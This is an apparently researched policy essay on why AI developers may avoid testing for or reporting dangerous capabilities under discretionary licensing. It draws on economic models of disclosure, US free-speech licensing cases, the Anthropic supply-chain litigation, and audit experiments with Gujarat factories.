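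The condition has no term for discretion, because a developer that cares only about expected money is indifferent between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100. Its willingness to report depends on how harsh it expects the response to be, whether or not the licensor has discretion. Suppose each release is worth 100. If a licensor with full discretion blocks one alarming model in five, the expected loss from reporting, R, is 20, and a fine of 80 secures honest reports. If a published rule bans every such model, R is 100 and the fine must be 400.

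A risk-averse developer will also care about the regulator's discretion. Kaplow and Shavell point out that risk-averse people value reporting because it brings a certain penalty instead of the uncertain one they would face if they concealed. Discretionary licensing removes this advantage because the outcome of reporting is uncertain too.

Suppose that a developer weighs a loss by its square, so that losing 100 is four times as bad as losing 50. If a published rule attaches a loss of exactly 50 to reporting, a fine of about 62 is enough to make the developer report. If officials instead have an even chance of imposing a loss of 100, the fine has to be 100. For a developer that cares only about expected money, the fine was 200 in both cases. Risk aversion therefore lowers the fine needed under either system, because concealment is also a gamble, but it lowers it more under fixed rules.

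Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at what the offender owns, which limits what fines can do. A young company with assets of 150 has little reason to fear a fine of 2,000 more than one of 200. It may also be more willing to gamble if a ban would put it out of business anyway.

### When a developer avoids the test

The reporting condition applies only to a developer that already has a bad result. Before that, it has to decide whether to look. Suppose that the law requires it to report what it finds but not to test, and that the fine is high enough to make it comply. Let c be the cost of the test and q the chance of a bad result. The developer pays c for certain and loses R with probability q, so it tests only if the benefit of testing is at least

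c + qR.

The benefit might include safer products, reassured customers or a lower chance of being sued. With c = 2 and q = 0.3, the test has to be worth at least 8 to the developer if the expected reporting loss is 20, and at least 17 if it is 50. A developer would therefore run a test with a benefit of 10 if the expected loss were 20, but not if it were 50.

| What the developer expects | R | Fine that makes it report | Benefit that makes it test |
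|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguards costing 20 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| Even chance of losing a release worth 100 | 50 | 200 | 17 |
| The same, plus loss of licences worth 300 if caught concealing | 50 | 0 | 17 |
| Certain loss of a release worth 100 | 100 | 400 | 32 |

The threat to other licences removes the need for a fine but leaves the test just as unattractive. Punishing concealment makes testing less attractive. Without a fine, a developer with R = 50 would hide a bad result at an expected cost of only 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the test would need a benefit of 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. A fine of 200 leads the developer to report a bad result, but raises the required benefit to 17. If the test is worth 10, the developer would test and conceal a bad result without the fine and wouldn't test with it, so the regulator receives no report either way.

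The same arithmetic favours weak tests. A test that costs 1 and finds the danger only half the time would reduce the chance of a bad result to 0.15, for a total expected cost of 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.5. If customers can't tell the tests apart and either would bring in 10, the developer runs the weak one. *Test Design* reaches the related conclusion that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate markets where sellers choose what information to provide, and that a public planner could make these markets more informative by raising the standard for a pass.

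Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller would test and disclose the results if disclosure was voluntary, but might not test if it was mandatory. If testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, a seller has every reason to test, since it can keep a bad result to itself. Buyers know this and don't believe a seller that claims not to have tested, so the seller ends up disclosing. Under a mandatory rule, a seller that says nothing can credibly claim not to have tested.

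In Polinsky and Shavell's model, where testing costs money, companies learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They can keep quiet about bad results, and a company that hasn't tested does worse because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A mandatory rule doesn't stop testing altogether, since companies can still use what they learn to set prices. With linear demand, the information is worth exactly half as much to the company as it is to society, so a company would probably test too little even without a threat of licensing.

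In this model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure helps only because companies run more tests, which show that some products are safe, and more people then buy them. Companies still hide the bad results, which are what a regulator concerned with catastrophic risk needs, so the model gives little reason to oppose reporting duties for AI. However, a company in the model can't make its product safer after seeing the result. A real developer can add safeguards, so a secret test might still do some good.

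Less testing can also be an improvement. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives parties too much incentive to gather information before a sale, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. A seller may otherwise spend money looking for flattering facts that don't improve the product. This reasoning doesn't apply very well to dangerous capability evaluations, because their results can change which safeguards a developer builds.

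Shavell's conclusion also depends on what the seller knows before investigating. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure leads to the best outcome if both sides start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more. AI developers usually know more, so a company may have a fair idea of which test would go badly before deciding whether to run it.

A regulator could require the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they give examples of how narrow testing rules tend to be. US manufacturers must test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that named specific AI tests could go out of date much faster than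 these.

Regulators can also hold a developer responsible for dangers it didn't know about. Suppose outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering the danger in an untested model, and the developer would then lose 350, just as if it had concealed a result. Skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.2 × 350 = 21, which is more than the expected cost of testing, 17, so the developer tests. If outsiders had only a one-in-ten chance, the expected cost of skipping the test would fall to 10.5, and the developer wouldn't test.

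### Why a regulator's promise may not be believed

The calculations so far treat R as fixed, but a regulator that wants honest reports could promise developers a mild response. Once it learns from a report that a model is dangerous, however, it has good reason to be strict. A developer can foresee this and discount the promise.

Economists call a version of this problem the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies central planners who set production targets for firms. A firm that produces a lot this year reveals that it could meet a higher target next year. If the planner can't commit to how it will revise targets, the firm produces less than it could. A salesman has the same problem when a good year raises his next quota.

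Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, analysed a similar relationship over two periods. The agent knows its own ability better than the principal does, and the principal revises the agent's terms after seeing its performance in the first period. Anything the agent reveals early on can therefore lead to worse terms for it later.

A developer that reports a dangerous capability also reveals something about its next model, and perhaps about its testing methods. Suppose officials require safeguards costing 20 on the current model, and the developer expects them to use the report to impose another 30 in costs on its next one. R is then 50 rather than 20. The fine needed for honest reporting rises from 80 to 200, and the benefit needed for testing rises from 8 to 17. The regulator learns less because it can't promise to disregard the report when it regulates the next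 model.

Because of the ratchet effect, discretion matters even when a developer cares only about expected money. A mild published rule can lower R in a way that an official's assurances can't. Developers would also believe a harsh published rule, but it would keep R high.

A regulator can encourage honest reporting without promising complete restraint. In models where the regulator must only treat a company fairly in the second period, and the company has to stay in the market, companies are willing to reveal their type in the first period, which they are not if the regulator has made no commitment. For dangerous models, restraint should have a limit, because a regulator that promised never to act on any report might receive very honest reports of models that it was then unable to stop.

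### Rewarding developers that report

Kaplow and Shavell assume the authority can keep its promises, and get a much more hopeful result. In their model, an offender can confess and pay a known penalty, r, or stay silent and face a chance p of paying a larger one, s. The authority sets r equal to ps or slightly below it. Everyone who commits the offence then confesses, and people have the same reason as before not to commit it. The authority saves money because it has to investigate only those who haven't confessed.

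With p = 0.2 and a total penalty of 250 for concealment, the penalty after a report should be at most 50. If inspectors fail to recognise half the violations they examine, the limit falls to 25. A regulator that is poor at finding hidden results therefore has to impose smaller penalties on developers that report them, or threaten much larger ones for concealment.

Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that the authority should inspect people most often when they report no harm, and less often the more serious the harm they report. Applied to AI, the regulator would focus its inspections on developers that report reassuring results. An agency with a small staff might be tempted to do the opposite, because alarming reports seem more urgent.

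Applying Kaplow and Shavell's economic model to dangerous capabilities raises two problems. First, the offenders in it already know what they did, so it leaves out a developer's decision about whether to look for dangerous capabilities. Second, a developer that finds one hasn't necessarily broken any law. The regulator restricts the AI system to prevent harm, so it can't sensibly waive a safeguard against biological weapons as a reward for reporting.

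A credible promise could still remove the part of R that is unrelated to making the current model safe. In the two-model example, the developer would pay 20 for safeguards either way, but the promise could spare it the other 30. A safe harbour is one legal form of such a promise. The promise would be less useful where the necessary safeguard is a ban, because most of R would then be unavoidable.

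### Work on AI developers

There is much less theory about AI specifically. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the closest argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though without a mathematical model. They argue that companies in safety-critical industries have a perverse incentive to avoid documenting dangers unless the law requires it. They cite common legal advice not to put risks in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. In this account, companies fear lawsuits more than licensors, but the effect on R is the same.

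Casper and colleagues recommend requiring developers to assess risks internally and report on those assessments, with further assessments commissioned from independent third parties. These measures would also address test avoidance. Casper and colleagues distinguish such "process" rules from "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and argue that uncertainty about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules early.

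They also consider the objection that reported information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that decision-makers would still have to be persuaded by the evidence, and that a democratic society shouldn't be shielded from it. This is a reasonable defence of collecting the information, but it doesn't address the ratchet effect. Developers who expect process rules to lead to substantive ones have a reason to produce less evidence from the start, and a documentation duty would have to be strong enough to overcome that incentive.

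*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the industry with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. The regulator can't observe what the companies' systems can do, so it has to act on public scores, incidents and news coverage. In some runs, language models make the organisations' decisions. The paper tests whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret. In the simulation, secrecy usually brings scores closer to customer satisfaction.

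The companies in the simulation decide how to divide their budgets, but not whether to tell the regulator about an alarming result. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do. A version with private test results, a reporting duty and a regulator that could block models would be a useful next step, but its conclusions would depend on the same unknown quantities as the simpler calculations.

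### Staff, rivals and reputation

The chance of discovery, p, strongly affects these calculations, and it depends on employees as well as government inspectors. Suppose that each employee who knows about a concealed result has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With eleven such employees, p is about 0.2. With thirty, it is about 0.45, and the fine needed when R is 50 falls from 200 to 60. A large testing team could therefore encourage honest reporting more than a large increase in fines.

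In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, because employees often own shares in the company and work for the same managers. A developer worried about leaks can also tell fewer people, which would make concealment safer and probably make testing worse.

Rivals might find dangerous capabilities that a developer missed or hid. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) show in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that companies have a reason to test one another's products and get those that violate standards blocked. Relying on competitors to test products can work well in an industry with a moderate number of companies that have strong brands and high-quality products, which seems to describe frontier AI fairly well. They also find that a regulator's own tests can crowd out testing by competitors and reduce companies' efforts to comply.

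However, a rival, like any outsider, can usually test only the released model. A rival may also choose not to report a capability that its own model shares, because the report would draw attention to both models. Many of the models Anthropic compared with Fable 5 could do the same thing.

Competition can also discourage voluntary disclosure. In a model co-written by the economist V. Joseph Hotz, companies with good products may keep quiet about quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare products more closely and drive prices down. This effect matters more for published summaries than for confidential reports to a regulator.

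Concern for reputation adds to D, but unevenly. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a recent model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which concern for its reputation leads a company to disclose the worst news, but it still withholds moderately bad news. If AI developers behaved this way, regulators would hear about the most alarming results and miss those just past a threshold.

The same paper describes a surprising result from Dye's later work: larger damages for non-disclosure can lead to less disclosure. Investors who expect compensation for hidden bad news are less wary of silence and pay more for the asset, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state does not insure the regulator against hidden bad news in this way. But heavy fines could still reduce disclosure if officials trusted them to keep developers honest and stopped questioning silence.

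Other work on lawsuits is more favorable to strict enforcement. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a company whose value changes over time and which can be sued for failing to disclose bad news. The risk of a lawsuit leads the company to disclose less good news, but a stricter legal environment can still efficiently get more information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

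Repeated dealings also give the regulator a reputation. If it punishes one honest report severely, it may receive fewer from other companies. A regulator that expects to deal with the same few companies for years therefore has a reason to show restraint. This incentive is weaker for an official who will leave office soon or who believes the reported model is an immediate danger.

Developers must estimate R from few government decisions, so a single one can change their estimates considerably. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that an alarming report will lose them a release worth 100. The government then blocks a competitor without explaining why. If they now think the chance is one in two, R rises from 10 to 50. The fine needed for honest reporting rises from 40 to 200, and the benefit needed to justify a test rises from 5 to 17, although no law has changed.

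## How courts have reasoned about licensing discretion and self-censorship

Since at least 1940, US courts have argued in free-speech cases under the First Amendment that an official with unlimited discretion over licences can silence people without ever refusing one. People hold back lawful speech because they fear how the authorities might respond, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This argument is the classic form of the claim that discretionary licensing suppresses reporting.

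### A mayor and some newspaper racks

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required newspapers to get an annual permit from the mayor before putting coin-operated racks on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but any reason would do, and he could attach whatever terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The publisher of the Plain Dealer challenged the rule in court without applying for a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988).

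Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a newspaper that needs a permit can't tell what will annoy the mayor, so it is cautious about what it prints. He imagined a paper that depends on street sales. Even if the mayor asks for nothing, the paper feels pressure to endorse him for re-election, or at least not to criticise him, so that its application goes through quickly.

The opinion then explains why a refusal is hard for a judge to review without published criteria. The mayor can think of an innocent reason afterwards, and the judge has no standard to check it against. A struggling newspaper may give in rather than sue. Even if it sues and wins, it can't recover the months it spent without racks.

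Standards address both problems, because applicants can see what matters and courts can check decisions against them. The city asked the justices to presume the mayor would act in good faith, but the majority refused. It required any limits on his discretion to appear in the ordinance itself, in a binding interpretation of it or in well-established practice. Economic models of regulators' promises support the same conclusion.

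The dissenting justices thought that because the city could have banned the racks altogether, it could also license them as it liked. The majority replied that a complete ban treats the mayor's friends and critics alike, but a discretionary permit lets him choose between them.

The Supreme Court also limited its argument to licences with a close connection to expression. Building permits rarely work as a means of censorship, though they could be used that way when an unpopular newspaper wants to build a printing plant. Lakewood's permits lasted only a year, which mattered because the mayor could consider what a newspaper had already printed when deciding whether to grant it another permit. An AI developer that will need approval for its next model is in a similar position to the newspaper.

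### Deadlines for the censor

The Supreme Court had dealt with delay in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The justices still overturned his conviction, because an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start a court case himself and might wait a long time for a decision. They set three requirements for a system of this kind:

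1. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or ask a court to stop it.
3. The court must decide promptly.

These safeguards limit the harm a mistaken or biased refusal can do. They would lower an AI developer's expected loss from reporting, because a developer with a good case might lose weeks of sales instead of a year's. However, the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permits unrelated to the content of speech, such as those for events in a park, need adequate standards but not these safeguards.

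The first requirement would also be hard to combine with safety licensing, which usually requires applicants to prove their products are safe. A regulator that had to prove within weeks that a model could help make a biological weapon would often fail, especially if the developer held most of the evidence.

### Encryption code and model weights

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. US law treated encryption software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching his method or presenting it at conferences.

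A federal district court in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards from *Freedman*. The government then moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's export rules, and the court ruled against those rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

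The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules for publicly available source code. The litigation eventually ended without another appeal ruling, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that courts should consider what the code can do.

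The Commerce Department's export rules became important for AI in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as the likely basis of the "standardless" letter that took Fable 5 offline.

It is unclear whether a developer could challenge such an order on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because these are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them number by number. They expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it. They acknowledge the possible counterargument that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can neatly separate what it does from what it expresses.

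Even if courts accepted that reply, Mark and Scher think a licensing regime for AI models, which Congress would have to create by statute, would probably survive because its procedures would protect developers sufficiently. They are less confident about a scheme to classify AI research as secret, since the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and support both policies, so a developer's lawyers would presumably take a less favourable view.

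### Pressure without a licence

Officials can also exert pressure when they have no formal power to refuse permission. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. It asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The commission could not ban or fine anyone, but a major distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because the distributor had not acted voluntarily.

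*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned the New York Department of Financial Services, which will also receive reports under New York's AI act. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that the department's head, Maria Vullo, had offered an insurer leniency for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The group did not yet have to prove its allegations at that stage of the case.

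A government could use similar methods to make a voluntary model review work like a licence. It would only need to let developers suspect that refusing would cause them trouble elsewhere. In both cases, though, the officials wanted to suppress the speech. An agency that collects capability reports normally wants more information, and suppression would be a side effect of how it uses the reports.

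### From newspapers to capability reports

In Lakewood, the mayor could stop the newspaper itself, whereas an AI developer seeks permission to release a model, and the report is evidence about that model. A builder who has to submit a soil survey may dread the results, but nobody would call the building permit censorship. A court that regarded models mainly as products would probably reason the same way about a license to release one.

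The law also requires developers to report, so a developer that leaves out a required test result may face a fine, whereas a newspaper can lawfully drop an editorial to please the mayor.

Requiring companies to report can also raise a free-speech problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they handled categories such as hate speech. A state could probably defend a duty to report AI test scores more easily, because scores are more factual, but a duty to give opinions about catastrophic risk might be more vulnerable to challenge.

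The remedy from *Lakewood* is also a poor fit for AI licensing. It requires neutral criteria, so that the mayor's decision doesn't depend on what the newspaper prints. An AI regulator has to base its decision on what the report contains, since the test is meant to show whether the model is dangerous. Published standards would remove the uncertainty about how the regulator will decide, but developers would still have a reason to avoid a bad score.

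The concern that bad motives are hard to detect applies much better to AI licensing. If officials blocked a model's release, a reviewing court would struggle to tell whether they feared the model or disliked its developer, particularly if the evidence was secret.

### A presumption about behaviour

The majority in *Lakewood* described the danger of self-censorship as "time-tested knowledge" and cited earlier cases. It did not show that the Plain Dealer or any other newspaper had softened an article.

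Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) explains why courts might reasonably protect speakers without evidence of how many people a law has silenced. Courts make mistakes, and people know it, so some lawful speakers stay silent for fear of wrongful punishment. Any rule will sometimes punish lawful speech and sometimes let harmful speech through. If punishing lawful speech is the worse mistake, the rule should lean towards protecting speakers.

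Wrongly releasing a frontier model that helps someone make a pathogen could be far worse than wrongly delaying a harmless one. Schauer's argument relies on wrongful restriction being the worse mistake, so it gives little reason to presume that an AI licensing regime does more harm than good. To decide whether it does, a legislator would need at least a rough idea of how much testing and reporting the regime suppresses.

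Courts often require proof of a speaker's state of mind before punishing speech, and they justify this as a way to reduce chilling effects. In *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013), Leslie Kendrick found that this justification relied on doubtful guesses about how speakers respond to legal rules. Her criticism is probably weaker for AI developers, which employ lawyers to read the rules and calculate the consequences. But a company with good lawyers may also be better at distinguishing a real threat from a remote one.

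### Anthropic's supply-chain litigation

Two courts have considered whether the US government retaliated against an AI developer for its speech. The dispute began when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the refusal on 26 February 2026.

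The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. An internal memorandum had justified one of the designations partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument. Officials had praised Claude for two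 years while similar restrictions applied, and raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Three days before the government acted, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

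Neither dispute is necessarily over. The California court issued a permanent injunction, but the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the designation upheld in Washington remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

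The two courts considered different statutes, and the California case also covered the wider ban. But they disagreed about why the government had acted in the same dispute, which is the difficulty that *Lakewood* predicts. The California court also had unusually good evidence of motive, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's attitude and ideology on social media. Retaliation would be much harder to prove against an official who kept his reasons private. Judge Lin distinguished the case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, won by the government, in which hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied an executive order.

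The California ruling is weaker evidence that anyone kept quiet. Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government didn't dispute this. The court cited warnings from 38 people working on AI that the measures would chill professional debate, and from trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. These warnings included no example of a developer withholding test results, and Anthropic itself responded by suing.

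According to the California court, Anthropic's public criticism provoked the punishment. Amodei had also told officials by email that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and those private exchanges remained respectful. A developer that accepted this view would have more reason to tone down its public statements than its confidential reports. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, treated the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as evidence of a security risk. A developer that wants government contracts might therefore hesitate to describe its safeguards in detail, even in a confidential report.

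## Experiments on disclosure, auditing and inspection

The judges in *Lakewood* presumed that newspapers censor themselves, but did not count how many had. Economists have tried to measure honest reporting by randomly assigning people or companies to different rules. None of the experiments below involved AI developers. One was a laboratory game, two involved factories in Gujarat, India, and one involved companies that Norway's environmental agency oversees.

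### How people read silence

Unravelling works only if the receiver of the reports is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Both also stated their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so some senders could gain by withholding bad news.

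If the regulator in the earlier example with five danger levels treats every silent developer as level 3.5 instead of level 5, developers at levels 4 and 5 both gain by keeping quiet. Their true average is 4.5, so the regulator is, on average, one level too lenient with them.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people may learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. An AI regulator would have few chances to learn this way, because it would see few releases each year and might never find out what a silent developer knew. A rule of "no evidence, no release" would avoid the problem because it doesn't require officials to be suspicious.

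The game is a fairly clean test of the reasoning behind unravelling, but it leaves out much of a developer's situation. The senders already had their information, so they didn't have to decide whether to run a test, and they didn't face an official who could ban their product.

### When factories hire their own auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each year, a factory had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

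The regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized factories they judged eligible for audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

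1. **Who chose the auditor.** The researchers assigned one to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. **Who paid.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Who checked.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. They re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
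4. **What accuracy earned.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories that were still under the old rules, which let them compare auditors' reported readings with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

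| | Independent re-check | Auditor's report | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factory hires the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, false readings tended to be just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A report of narrow compliance probably attracts less attention than a spotless one. The auditors also missed some very clean factories, presumably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring.

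Advance notice could also explain part of the gap, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, while the re-checks were unannounced. But it does not easily explain the difference between the two groups, since factories under the new rules also knew the date of the audit and had more reason to prepare for it.

The new rules are also unlikely to have simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution under the new rules, so their honesty depended on who paid them and who might check their work.

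Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. This is consistent with the bonus having helped, though the comparison over time wasn't randomised. The re-checks may also have had their own effect. Auditors whose work under the old rules had recently been re-checked appeared to report more accurately at other factories under those rules, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

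For AI, the result bears most directly on tests by evaluators whom a developer selects and pays. Certificates and the threat of losing them didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the factories remained their customers. The pile-up below the limit also suggests checking AI developers' reports for too many models reported just below a company's danger threshold. However, Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 readings, and there are far too few frontier models for a similar analysis to be convincing.

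### What the factories did about it

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

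Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

How the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. In its records, closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of its actions when it found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit. A factory far over the limit could lose its electricity, but one slightly over had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

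This supports part of the case for giving the recipient of reports some power. The factories changed their behaviour because the regulator could act on what the auditors told it. But the reports came from auditors, whom the factories could no longer replace after the reform. An AI developer that writes its own report has more ways to respond to the same threat than the factories did.

### The factories that filed nothing

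Factories could still avoid an honest audit by not submitting one. In a typical year of the experiment, about 30% of the sample filed no report. Some had closed or changed their products, others disputed that the rules covered them, and some risked not filing. The usual excuse was "We aren't eligible." An AI developer could use "we didn't test for that" in much the same way.

There is no clear sign that fear of honest auditors led more factories to stop filing under the new rules. In the first year, 70% filed under the new rules and 74% under the old ones. In the second year, 70% filed under the new rules and 64% under the old ones. Either difference could be due to chance. The first-year numbers are too imprecise to rule out a fall of around ten percentage points, so they are only modest evidence against suppression.

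Under the old rules, the dirtiest factories may often have failed to file reports. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at factories that had filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Missing reports from very dirty factories could explain this, because leaving those factories out makes the comparison group look cleaner and the reform look less effective. The researchers attribute the missing reports to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

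Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a severe response suppresses reporting. The evidence is indirect, because nobody randomly varied the penalties, and the researchers inferred who was missing by comparing two estimates. If they are right, the average report looked fine, but the most important reports were never made. A government that counted only how many AI developers had filed could miss the same problem.

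### Inspectors who choose their targets

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors to factories. The same four economists tested whether more inspections would help while they ran the audit experiment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the results.

Inspectors normally chose which factories to visit, and they concentrated on a few. Half of the factories got fewer than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the experiment, the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, but it had to assign the extra visits at random within that group. Teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist made the extra visits, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies.

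The extra visits achieved little. A 2014 version of the study reported that the factories in this group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, and the factories complied only slightly better. Duflo and colleagues suspected that most of the extra visits had gone to the wrong factories. They estimated in 2014 that an average inspection in this group cost a factory about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

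The researchers used the results to model how the regulator and the factories behave, so that they could estimate the value of the inspectors' judgement. In their simulations, visits that inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result, because the experiment compared normal inspections with normal inspections plus random ones and had no group in which inspectors chose extra visits themselves. The inspectors had poor information about which factories were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

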